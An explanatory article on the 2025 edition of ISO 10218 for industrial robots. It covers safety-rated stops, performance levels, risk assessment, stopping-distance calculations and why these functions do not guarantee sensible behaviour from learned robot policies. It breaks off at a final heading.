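# Safety-rated stops, speed limits and workspace limits for industrial robots under ISO 10218, and what they do not guarantee about learned policies

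## Robot cells, safety functions and learned policies

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint, pack and move parts in factories and warehouses. It requires a robot's maker and the company that installs it to provide functions that stop the arm, slow it down or keep it inside a set space. These functions must work whatever program is moving the arm. For decades that program was a fixed sequence that a technician wrote or taught. Some arms now run a learned policy, a model trained on examples or by trial and error, so nobody writes out their movements in advance. The safety functions still apply to these arms, but they do not guarantee that the policy will pick up the right part, grip it properly or act sensibly in situations its training did not include.

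### The cell and its two control paths

Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) defines an industrial robot as the arm and its motors, the robot control and the means of programming the robot, including any communications interface. To do a job, the robot also needs a gripper or other tool, workpieces, a task program and often a conveyor or a press. ISO calls the whole a robot application. Roberta Nelson Shea, compliance officer of the robot maker Universal Robots and a long-standing chair of robot safety committees, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the application becomes a robot cell once safeguards protect people from it. These safeguards can be laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions instead of a fence.

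Two control paths lead to the arm. One runs through the ordinary robot controller, called the motion controller. It takes a command, such as a new position for the gripper, calculates the joint angles needed, and adjusts the motor currents many times a second until the measured angles match. It carries out a bad command as accurately as a good one. It may reject a target that the arm cannot reach, but nobody relies on such checks to protect people.

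The other path runs through the safety controller. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, describes such a path as a chain of sensor, logic and actuator. A switch detects that the gate is open, the logic processes the signal, and a switching element cuts the power to the drives. In a robot that can monitor its own speed or position, the safety controller also compares the joint angles with stored limits.

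The two controllers often share a cabinet. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems (ISO, 2023), allows the safety-related parts to be separate from the machine's control system or an integral part of it. In either arrangement, the safety path has priority over the motion controller. It can stop a movement that the motion controller has started, and no motion command can cancel that stop.

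### Safety functions and performance levels

A safety function is a function of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Stopping the arm when the gate opens is one, because if it fails, the arm can hit whoever walks in, but counting finished parts is not, since a wrong count puts nobody in danger. According to DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a designer now has to specify each safety function in detail, including its trigger, the required reaction and the required reliability. The specification for the gate might require the arm to stop and stay still when the gate opens, at performance level d.

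The performance level (PL) is the reliability grade. ISO 13849-1 defines five levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest), each corresponding to a range of average dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. The table shows these ranges, as reproduced by the technical publisher Certifico, beside the safety integrity level (SIL), a parallel scale from IEC 62061.

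| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in | Comparable SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 hours | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million hours | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours | SIL 3 |

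Most safety functions of an industrial robot need PL d, which means between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. At the worse end of that range, a safety function in a cell that runs 6,000 hours a year would fail dangerously about once in 167 years. Across a thousand such cells, the same function would fail up to six times a year. A failure can hurt someone only if someone needs the function before the fault is found.

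If a machine's own standard does not set the required performance level (PL), the designer derives it from three questions that IFA sets out: how bad the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could still get out of the way. A serious injury, rare exposure and little chance of escape lead to PL d. To reach the required level, the designer can choose components that seldom fail, add self-tests that find faults early, and duplicate channels so that a single fault does not disable the safety function.

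The failure rate covers random hardware faults, such as a relay contact that welds shut. IFA distinguishes these from systematic faults, such as software or logic errors, which are in the system from its design onwards. No failure rate captures systematic faults, so ISO 13849-1 addresses them through rules for the development process. IFA adds that the safety-related parts reduce risk only if someone defined the function correctly at the outset. If an integrator sets a speed limit too high, a PL d function will reliably enforce that incorrect limit.

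### Two parts, and a new edition in 2025

Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot makers. It treats the robot as partly completed machinery, because an arm's hazards cannot be fully listed until it has a tool and a task. Part 2 is for integrators, who turn the arm into an application and a cell. Nelson Shea points out that Part 2 applies to any company that does the integration, so a factory that buys an arm and sets it up itself has the integrator's duties, even if it is unaware of them.

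The integrator depends on figures that only the robot's maker has. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They found that the robot's handbook must now give the performance data of every safety function, including its PL or SIL, its failure rate and its response time. The integrator needs the response time to work out how far the arm travels before it stops.

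ISO published both parts of the new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. According to Nelson Shea, the main change is that it states explicitly what a careful reader of the 2011 edition had to infer. The old Part 1 required only a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20. The contents list of ISO (2025) shows separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops, speed limit monitoring, standstill monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, and software limits on where the arm may move. Some terms also changed, which matters to anyone using an older manual. The "safety-rated monitored stop" of 2011 is now "monitored standstill", and "safety-rated soft axis and space limiting" is now software-based and dynamic limiting.

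The required levels now vary more between safety functions. Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, writes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the old edition generally required safety functions to have PL d and a structure that survives any single fault. Part 2 now assigns each function a default, which is PL d for a protective stop and the reduced-speed limit, and PL c for an emergency stop. A designer may depart from the default after a more thorough risk assessment. Umbreit calls the annex with these defaults informative, which would make it guidance, but ISO's contents list marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, so an integrator should treat it as binding.

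Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes. Class I covers arms too weak to pose a significant hazard. Hartmann and colleagues list its limits as a manipulator mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 newtons (roughly the weight of 5 kg) and a speed of 250 mm/s. PL b or SIL 1 is enough for these robots. A robot that exceeds any of the three limits belongs to Class II and needs PL d and SIL 2. Umbreit expects the vast majority of robots to fall into Class II. The speed limit alone makes that likely, because an arm moving at 250 mm/s takes four seconds to travel a metre, which is slow for production work.

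The new edition also incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share their space with people. The specification's force and pressure limits for contact with the human body are now in Part 2. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only an application can be collaborative. For example, the same slow, light arm is more dangerous when it hands over a knife than when it hands over a sponge.

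### Legal standing

ISO 10218 is a voluntary standard, and its legal weight depends on how each jurisdiction uses it. The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025) reports that the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, published the US version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, in September 2025. It replaces the 2012 edition. The US version is also voluntary, but Robotics 24/7's *How suppliers are preparing for new robot safety standards* describes compliance as commercially necessary.

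In the European Union, the binding text is the Machinery Directive, which sets essential health and safety requirements in general terms. The European Commission publishes in the Official Journal a list of standards that satisfy the Directive. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 to that list on 7 September 2026. Since then, authorities must presume that a machine built to those standards meets the requirements those standards cover. A manufacturer may instead show by other means that its machine is safe. The presumption applies only to what the standard covers, and the contents list of Part 1 has no clause on machine learning.

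A copyright dispute delayed the listing until 19 months after publication. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the public must have free access to harmonised standards, and ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart IEC went to court over the consequences. IBF Solutions' *Current developments regarding ISO and IEC standards in the EU Official Journal* reports that new international standards stayed off the list until a settlement in autumn 2025 and the reviews that followed it. Accounts from before September 2026 are therefore out of date on this point, including one by Hartmann and colleagues from February 2026, which described the new Part 1 as lacking mandatory regional endorsement. The current list lapses on 20 January 2027, when the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive.

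### Learned policies

A technician teaches a conventional robot program by moving the arm to a series of points and storing them. The motion controller then replays the path through those points. A camera system may shift the points slightly to match a part's position, but the path still has a known shape, and an integrator can run the whole path slowly before anyone depends on it.

A learned policy generates a robot's movements as it runs instead of following a stored path. It is usually a neural network that takes in camera images, joint angles and often a written instruction, and outputs the next short stretch of movement at least several times a second. In 2025, Ambi Robotics, a Californian maker of parcel-sorting machines, introduced a model, PRIME-1, to guide how its arms pick up packages. Later that year, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, reported that its policy π*0.6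 had assembled packaging boxes for a factory.

Engineers train such policies in two main ways. In learning from demonstrations, a person steers the arm through the task hundreds or thousands of times while a computer records each observation *o* together with the person's action *a*. Training then adjusts the network π so that its outputs come close to the recorded actions. In the simplest version it minimises the average squared error over the *N* recorded pairs:

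L = (1/N) Σ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error, often in simulation, and training makes the actions that earned a high score more likely. Many policies combine the two.

The sum in the formula runs over recorded situations only. The range of objects, scenes, lighting, robot states and instructions in those recordings makes up the policy's training conditions, and training does not determine what the network will do outside that range. The network still outputs a command there, and usually nothing in that command indicates that the situation is unfamiliar. The result is often fine. For example, a policy trained on hundreds of different boxes may well handle one that was not in the recordings. But a new lamp, a glossy wrapper or a camera knocked a few degrees out of line can be enough to make it fail, and it is hard to predict which changes will matter.

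Errors can also compound. A small mistake takes the arm to a position that the demonstrators never visited, where the policy is less accurate, so the next mistake is likely to be larger. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed a policy that copies a demonstrator and errs with probability ε at each step while it is on the demonstrator's path. They showed that over a task of *T* steps, the expected number of errors can grow as εT² in the worst case, compared with εT if the errors were independent. With ε at 0.001 and a task of 200 steps, that means 40 errors instead of 0.2. Real policies usually do much better than the worst case, partly because engineers add demonstrations of how to recover.

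A taught program also fails when conditions change. If a part lies 5 cm from its usual place and no camera corrects for the offset, the gripper misses the part, but the arm still follows the path that the integrator checked. With a learned policy, the same offset can change the arm's path.

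## Defining the application and assessing its risks

Part 2 requires a risk assessment of the whole robot application before an integrator sets any limit. The 2011 edition concentrated on the robot system, a narrower term that left out the workpieces and the program. The introduction to Part 2, in BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), illustrates why they matter by comparing a hot metal bolt, which is a small but harmful payload, with a large, harmless box of paper tissues. According to the introduction, the hazards of robots are well known, but their sources often differ between applications, so the standard cannot list them all.

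OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, recommends separate assessments even for two identical cells in the same plant, because the cells may handle different parts, or one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway.

A learned policy serves as the task program, so it is part of the application. The integrator has to assess what the arm might do under the policy's control, even if another company trained the policy. Neither Part 1 nor Part 2 lists a clause on machine learning in its contents, so the general rules apply.

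### Scope

Part 2 applies to industrial environments, meaning workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people allowed in are working adults. ISO excludes some uses, including medical and healthcare robots, consumer products, and service robots that the public can approach. Laboratory automation does not count as medical, so an arm that moves sample tubes can still be in scope.

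Some exclusions apply to a particular hazard rather than a whole robot. If an integrator mounts an arm on a mobile platform, Part 2 does not cover the hazards of the platform's travel. In the United States, ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. Part 2 also excludes hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access, so a factory that opens its cell to visitors needs more than this standard. Developers often demonstrate learned policies in homes or on wheeled robots, where compliance with ISO 10218 in a factory is not evidence of safety.

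### The assessment and its tasks

The method comes from ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery. The integrator defines what the machine is for and who will use it, identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each, decides whether that risk is acceptable, and reduces it if not. The 2011 edition of Part 2 described this process. Hartmann and colleagues found that the new edition instead refers to ISO 12100 for the process and specifies what the integrator must take into account. The list of tasks to consider has grown from 10 to 22 and runs from commissioning to disposal, including software integration, changes to the application and reinstallation.

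The assessment goes task by task because a moving arm endangers only the people near it, and the task determines who is near it and how often. Some tasks have nothing to do with the robot, such as OSHA's example of replacing a ceiling lamp above the cell.

The integrator must consider the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as people climbing into a cell. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over a safety fence when opening it would have cut the robot's power. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts that he then accidentally activated the arm and it crushed him. Three years later an American die-cast operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the rear end of the robot fatally pinned him against a post. An assessment that looks only at the gripper would miss this hazard.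 Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, report that the operator had 15 years' experience and that many considered him among the most adept at working with the plant's two robots.

### What people were doing when they got hurt

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths by searching the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot". Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots, and 32 involved a robot that made contact with the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance was under way in 24 cases. In 12 of the 17 maintenance cases whose records describe the work, the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

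The census has no separate code for robots, so the search may have missed some deaths. Maintenance appears in the records of 16 of the 22 deaths from 2005 onwards, compared with 8 of the 19 earlier deaths. Part of that increase may come from better records, because the census began allowing much longer descriptions in 2011.

Records of nonfatal injuries show which parts of the body robots injure. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that OSHA collected from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The paper recommends guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs. For example, a scanner that detects legs near the floor can miss a hand reaching across a table.

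The largest and mildest set of cases comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 claims. Of these, 85% involved medical care only or at most seven days off work. Among the 724 claims whose descriptions showed whether the robot had power, 202 involved a robot without power. About a fifth of all claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and a tenth from slips, trips and falls. Stopping the arm would prevent few of these injuries, so the assessment has to cover more than dangerous movements.

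The Ohio study classes 76% of claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but arms designed to share a space with people were rare for much of the period, so many of these claims probably came from people working with ordinary robots. Annual claims fell by 51%, which the study links partly to better safety standards. It did not count the robots in use or the hours people spent near them, so the data cannot confirm that explanation.

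None of the three studies deals specifically with learned policies, but they show that a risk assessment needs separate entries for jams, dirty sensors and faults as well as for normal production. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker. In a cell with a learned policy, the cameras are sensors too, and wiping a lens changes the image the policy acts on.

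### Motions that nobody can list in advance

An integrator can list the motions of a taught program and measure how close they come to the fence. OSHA notes that these motions are predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, although a rarely used branch of a complex program can still surprise people.

Engineers use learned policies where workpieces and surroundings vary, so the arm's path varies too. An integrator who watches the policy for a day sees only the paths it produces from that day's images, and later images will differ. *AI Accelerator Safety*, part of Universal Robots' manual for a product that lets AI models direct the company's arms, advises users to expect sudden motions and unpredictable patterns of movement, and to restrict foot traffic within the arm's reach during AI experiments and demonstrations. It also advises them to check the program's state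 before assuming that a motionless arm has stopped, because the arm may only be waiting.

The trade-press article *Rethinking robotic safety* (Robotics 24/7) argues that methods such as ISO 12100 assume pre-programmed paths whose worst case an engineer can bound and document. It says AI breaks that assumption because its behaviour is random, but randomness is a minor part of the problem. A network that always gives the same output for the same image would be just as hard to assess, because nobody can list all the images. An engineer can still bound the worst case, as long as the bound does not depend on the program.

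The conservative answer is to assume that the arm may make any motion its safety functions allow. Call the restricted space *R*. This is the part of the arm's reach to which limiting devices or safety-rated software confine it, including the distance it travels after a limit triggers a stop. If the safety functions also hold every part of the arm, tool and workpiece to a speed of at most *v*ₘₐₓ, the set of motions to assess is:

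M = {(x, v) : x ∈ R, ‖v‖ ≤ vₘₐₓ}

Here *x* is the position of any part of the arm, tool or workpiece, and *v* is its velocity. The integrator treats every combination in *M* as possible at any moment, including a sudden start from rest. If a motion in *M* could injure a person doing one of the listed tasks, the integrator includes that hazard in the assessment, even if no one has seen the policy make that motion. The integrator also assumes that the gripper may open at any time unless a safety function keeps it closed.

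Only safety-rated limits make *M* smaller. A speed cap in the policy's own software does not, nor does a motion controller setting that nobody has built or assessed as a safety function, nor does a long record of good behaviour. Risk depends on severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm, and a policy's success rate measures none of these directly. The chance of avoiding harm may even be lower than with a taught program, because someone who works beside a taught arm learns its pattern of motion and knows when to lean back, while a policy can change its pattern without warning.

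Under this assumption, the cell may need a larger fence or a slower arm than the policy's usual movements would justify. However, the list of possible motions remains valid after retraining, provided that the safety limits, the tool and the workpieces stay the same. Hazards that can arise even when the arm stays within every limit, such as loading the wrong part, need a separate analysis.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on applying ISO 12100 to machine learning, covers machine learning designed to act within specific limits. According to BSI's summary, it does not apply to systems designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, or to AI in safety-related sensors and controls. An integrator can use safety functions to set limits that hold even when the policy is wrong.

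### An example cell

In an example cell, a fixed arm picks mixed steel parts, each weighing 3 kg, from a bin and loads them into a fixture where an operator also works. The arm makes 600 picks an hour, one every six seconds, and moves at up to 1.0 m/s. Its policy uses images from two cameras and sends about ten target positions a second to the motion controller, so each pick takes about 60 targets and the arm can travel 10 cm between targets. In a year of 6,000 operating hours, the cell makes 3.6 million picks, so a fault that occurs once in a million picks will happen three or four times a year on average.

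The cell is in scope because the arm is fixed and only working adults have access. Production needs a speed of 1.0 m/s, but until a safety function enforces that limit, the assessment has to use the arm's full speed and reach. The table lists the main tasks and hazards, with the worst case that the integrator should assume.

| Task | How someone could get hurt | Worst case to assume |
|---|---|---|
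| Working at the fixture | The arm or a part strikes the operator, or traps a hand against the fixture | The arm arrives at any moment, from any side, at the highest speed allowed |
| Standing or walking nearby | A falling part hits a leg or foot | The gripper opens anywhere in the restricted space |
| Freeing a jammed part | The arm crushes a hand or head against the bin | A motionless arm starts again without warning |
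| Cleaning or adjusting a camera | The arm strikes the person | The changed image sets off a movement |
| Refilling the bin | The arm strikes the person or the new load | The arm reaches for the bin during the refill |
| Recording demonstrations | The arm strikes someone inside the cell | The person steering it makes a mistake |
| Trying out a retrained policy | The arm strikes an engineer who is watching closely | The arm moves in ways nobody has seen before |
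| Repairing the arm or gripper | Electric shock, escaping compressed air, or an arm that sags | Energy remains in the equipment after the arm stops |

The fixture is the most serious entry, because the operator is there for much of the shift with both hands within the arm's reach. OSHA's manual suggests asking first whether the person and the robot have to share a workstation at all. A turntable with two fixtures could let the operator work on one side of a barrier while the arm loads the other. Because this removes the hazard, it ranks above guards and safety functions, which rank above warnings and training. According to OSHA, warnings should not be the main protection against any risk rated medium or higher. If a turntable isn't practical for the job, the operator and the arm share the space, and the assessment must also cover each way they could touch.

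A falling part also affects where people may stand. If the gripper opens 1 m above the floor while moving horizontally at 1.0 m/s, the part falls for 0.45 seconds and lands about 45 cm further on. It can then bounce or roll, so the floor just outside the arm's reach is not safe.

Steel parts dropping into a fixture are also loud. Part 2 does not cover noise, so in the European Union the integrator has to show separately that the cell meets the legal noise requirement.

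How often people have to free jammed parts depends on the policy. At 600 picks an hour, if one pick in 200 ends in a jam that needs a person, someone enters the cell three times an hour, or 24 times in an eight-hour shift. If one pick in 20,000 does, someone enters about once every 33 hours. The policy's reliability therefore affects risk by changing how often people are exposed, though it does not shrink the set of motions the arm might make. Frequent jams also make misuse more likely. If stopping and restarting the cell takes a minute, 24 entries take 24 minutes out of production per shift, and the integrator should foresee that someone will try to reach in without opening the gate.

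## Choosing the stops and calculating the stopping distance

Most tasks in the example cell's risk assessment are safe only if the arm stops before a person reaches it and stays still until that person has left. For each task, the integrator has to decide what triggers the stop, whether the motors stay powered afterwards, and what must happen before the arm moves again.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops

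A person starts an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. It must end every hazardous function of the machine, which in a larger cell can include a conveyor or a press as well as the arm. A protective stop starts automatically when a safeguard, such as a gate switch or a light curtain, detects someone, or when the robot exceeds a safety limit. It has to end only the hazards that the safeguard controls.

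The emergency stop can have a lower default level (PL c) than the protective stop (PL d) because nobody should depend on it alone. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, treats them as an addition to other protection. Someone needs about a second to notice a wrong movement and hit the button, and in that time an arm at 1.0 m/s travels about a metre. A learned policy makes the button even less dependable, because the start of a movement may not show an observer where the arm is going.

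The 2025 edition adds a normal stop for uses such as ending a shift. According to Umbreit's article for IBF Solutions, it should bring the machine to rest safely, without releasing a load, and discourage people from misusing the emergency stop. An operator who has to help a learned policy several times an hour will want a convenient way to pause the arm, and without a normal stop, the emergency stop is the obvious choice.

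The default levels are in Annex C of Part 2. Otto Görnemann, a machine safety expert at the sensor maker SICK, described the annex as binding in KANBrief's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023), when the standard was in final draft. He explained that an integrator who departs from a default may choose the risk assessment method but has to use the annex's risk parameters and thresholds. Similar cells should then end up with similar levels.

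### Stop categories and monitored standstill

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. In category 0, the control system cuts power to the motors at once, and on most arms spring-loaded brakes then clamp the joints. Each joint stops at its own rate, so the gripper can leave its planned path. In category 1, the motors slow the arm under control, and the power goes off once the arm is still. Category 2 is the same except that the power stays on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

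A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so the arm could start again at any moment. With monitored standstill, the safety controller monitors the joints and stops the arm immediately if it moves. OSHA notes that keeping the power on lets work resume sooner and reduces wear on the electrical switches. The Machinery Directive allows a stop that leaves the motors powered, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stop. *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition of Part 2, links that requirement to the standard's clauses on monitored standstill and protective stops.

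The 2011 edition listed this kind of stop among the methods for letting people and robots share a space. According to KANBrief, the committee removed it from that list because many non-collaborative applications also need it to prevent unintended starts. In the example cell, it could hold the arm still while the operator reaches into the fixture.

A motionless arm may only be waiting for its next target. Unless the safety controller is monitoring the standstill, no safety function will react when the arm starts moving toward that target. People near the cell therefore need an indicator that shows the safety controller's state.

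### Enabling devices, restart interlocks and reset

Someone who teaches the robot or looks for a fault may have to stand beside it while it has power. That person holds an enabling device, a three-position switch that allows movement only in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder triggers a protective stop, because a startled person may do either. Umbreit gives the default level for this function as PL d or SIL 2.

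KANBrief reports that every portable control station that can start a movement, including a phone or tablet, needs an enabling device and an emergency stop. A tablet that only monitors the process needs neither. By that rule, a tablet that only displays camera images needs neither device, but one that an engineer can use to launch the policy needs both.

After a protective stop, a restart interlock prevents the arm from restarting automatically when the cause of the stop is gone. A person can walk through a light curtain and stand behind it, where the beams no longer detect them. The control system therefore keeps the arm stopped until someone presses a reset button. Under ISO 13849-1, this button must be outside the danger zone with a good view of it, and pressing it must not start the machine but only allow a separate start command to take effect.

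Monitored standstill can work without this step. OSHA allows the robot to resume automatically if sensors continuously monitor the space and confirm that nobody is in it. For automatic resumption, the integrator has to make sure no one can stand where the sensors cannot detect them.

### From the light curtain to the brakes

Suppose the example cell has a light curtain across the opening where a worker refills the bin. When the worker's arm interrupts a beam, the curtain switches off its output signal. A safety input module passes the change to a safety PLC, a factory control computer with built-in fault checks. The PLC sends a stop signal to the robot's safety controller, which makes the drives slow the robot and then cuts their power. The spring-loaded brakes, which need current to stay open, then close.

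The policy is not part of this chain, so it cannot delay or cancel the stop. It may send five or six more targets during a 0.55-second stop, but the arm still stops. The arm would also stop if the computer running the policy had crashed.

Each link takes time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the delays in a Siemens demonstration cell, where a light curtain guards a small humanoid robot that picks up and drops cubes. Some figures come from data sheets or settings, and others from measurements.

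| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the interruption | 11 ms |
| Safety input reads the signal | 4 to 10 ms |
| Safety PLC processes it | 15 to 40 ms |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30 to 39 ms, or up to 192 ms if the connection fails |
| Robot's computer receives the message | 5 to 20 ms |
| Robot comes to rest | 300 to 1,000 ms |

The 192 ms comes from a watchdog, a timer that makes the robot stop if valid messages no longer arrive. The worst-case delays before the robot starts to stop add up to 120 ms with a working connection and 273 ms with a failed one. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, assuming a working connection. Using the watchdog limit instead gives 1.27 seconds. Their tests support the longer figure, since the robot took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds to stand still when they deliberately cut the connection.

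The example cell's reaction time of 0.15 seconds would cover a chain with the 120 ms delay but not one with the 273 ms delay. At 1.0 m/s, the arm would travel 27 cm during the longer delay before it began to brake. An integrator who uses wireless safety signals has to use the watchdog limit in the calculation, because a person may enter just as the connection fails.

The failure rates of the links also add up. The same paper cites a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, in which two electrical switches called contactors cut the power. The button and its input, the safety PLC and the contactors have a combined rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 136 million hours, which is low enough for PL e.

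### Calculating the stopping distance

The arm keeps its speed during the reaction time and then slows down. If *v* is the speed, *t*ᵣ the reaction time and *a* the deceleration, the stopping distance *s* and the stopping time *t* are:

s = v·tᵣ + v²/(2a)

t = tᵣ + v/a

In the example cell, the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, the reaction time is 0.15 seconds and the brakes decelerate the arm at 2.5 m/s². The arm travels 0.15 m before braking and 0.20 m while braking, so it stops after 0.55 seconds, having moved 0.35 m in total. The table shows how these figures change with speed.

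| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.04 m | 0.01 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.08 m | 0.05 m | 0.13 m | 0.35 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.35 m | 0.55 s |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.80 m | 1.10 m | 0.95 s |

Doubling the speed from 1.0 to 2.0 m/s triples the stopping distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. As in the risk assessment, the calculation must use the highest speed that the safety functions allow. The required distance between the light curtain and the arm also depends on the stopping time, since a person keeps moving while the arm slows down.

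Payload and reach affect the deceleration. If a joint brakes with torque *τ*, and the arm, gripper and part together resist the change of speed like a mass *m* at distance *r* from the joint, the gripper slows down at about:

a = τ/(m·r)

A heavier load or a longer reach therefore means weaker braking. When the arm moves downwards, gravity also works against the brakes.

The example figure of 2.5 m/s² has to be the worst case, with the arm as far out as the restricted space allows and the heaviest load the gripper could lift. That load may be two parts stuck together, 6 kg instead of 3 kg, since a policy can easily pick up both. If *m* is 20 kg with two parts and 17 kg with one, an integrator who measured the stop with one part and the arm at 80 per cent of its reach would record about 3.7 m/s² and a total distance of 0.29 m. A limit based on that measurement would allow 6 cm too little stopping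 distance in the worst case.

Part 1 prescribes how robot makers measure stopping performance. Hartmann and colleagues report that Annex H specifies measurements at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of the arm's maximum speed, payload and extension, and that it now covers category 2 stops too. Testing every combination would give 27 results for each kind of stop. If a cell's conditions fall between two tested values, it is safer to use the result for the higher speed, heavier load or longer reach.

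To measure a stop, an engineer runs the arm under the chosen conditions, triggers the stop and records the arm's position until it is still. Ding and colleagues plan to combine controller logs with high-speed video on a shared clock to separate the reaction time from the braking time. They will run 20 to 30 trials per scenario and report the best, average and worst results. A safety calculation should use the worst result, since about half the stops may take longer than the average.

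Annex H applies only to robots that have no safety function for limiting their stopping time or stopping distance. Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2011 edition included neither function. A robot with such a function typically calculates its stopping time or distance from its current speed and position, and slows down if the result would exceed the set limit. The integrator still has to add the delays of the light curtain and the safety PLC, which are outside the robot.

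The arm can travel farther in a category 1 stop than the formula suggests if the motors fail to brake. If the safety controller waits 0.4 seconds for the motors to slow the arm before cutting the power, and the motors keep running at full speed, the arm travels 0.55 m before the mechanical brakes close. It travels another 0.20 m after that if the mechanical brakes slow it as hard as the motors would have. The total is 0.75 m instead of 0.35 m. A safety controller that checks whether the speed is falling can cut the power much sooner.

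Monitored standstill also allows a little movement. If a faulty command makes the arm accelerate from rest at 2.5 m/s², and the safety function takes the full 0.15 seconds to react, the arm moves almost 6 cm before it stops. The monitoring inside a robot usually reacts faster, but even a movement of a few centimetres can crush a finger against the fixture.

### When stopping causes harm

A stop can make the gripper drop its load, because some grippers hold a part with suction or compressed air and let go when the supply fails. A gripper with springs that keep it closed, or a valve that traps the air, can hold the part without power.

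The arm itself can also fall. OSHA warns that a burst hydraulic line can let an arm drop onto a worker. On an electric arm, a worn brake may fail to hold the weight once the motors are off. According to KANBrief, robots now need a safety function that checks whether the arm is holding its position wherever safety depends on the arm staying in place.

If the arm has trapped someone, stopping it does not free them, because the brakes hold it against them. Both parts of the standard therefore have a clause on moving the robot without drive power, and the cell's handbook has to explain how to do it. Releasing the brakes by hand can free a person pinned from the side, but if the arm is above them, it may sink further and make things worse. Rescuers may have to support the arm first, so the people who work at the cell should practise the procedure.

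Ding and colleagues point out that cutting the power to a two-legged walking robot is dangerous because the robot falls over, whereas machine safety normally treats a machine without power as safe. Their robot has to keep balancing after it stops. If the stop signal arrives mid-step, the robot must first put its foot down, and stopping too suddenly can also make it fall.

The robot stayed upright in all 12 trials with a broken connection. That is too few trials to establish a failure rate for the software that keeps the robot balanced, and Ding and colleagues do not claim one. Stopping this robot depends on that software, so the safety chain cannot bypass it the way the example cell's chain bypasses the policy. The example cell avoids this problem because its arm is bolted down and its brakes hold without power.

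A stop may also leave the work half finished, with a part partly in the fixture or wedged in the bin. For this reason, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that automation teams should define approved exit states, which are the conditions a robot should reach when it loses permission to continue a task. Gill-Lakhowal separates losing permission from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe but unauthorized. For example, a supervisor might withdraw permission because the wrong batch of parts is in the bin, or a runtime monitor might raise an alarm.

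If the example arm is carrying a part at that moment, the approved exit could be to put the part back in the bin and then stop. A taught program should control this movement, since the policy is no longer allowed to control the arm. Any interruption of the light curtain by a person must still trigger a protective stop, regardless of the exit plan.

The article recommends withdrawing permission at random points, comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan, and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors and who approved the exit. In the example cell, a test could withdraw permission at each of the roughly 60 targets in a pick. The proposal comes from the trade press, and neither part of ISO 10218 lists exit states in its contents. It is still useful for non-urgent stops, because the integrator has to decide in advance where the arm and the part should end up.

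### Restarting a policy

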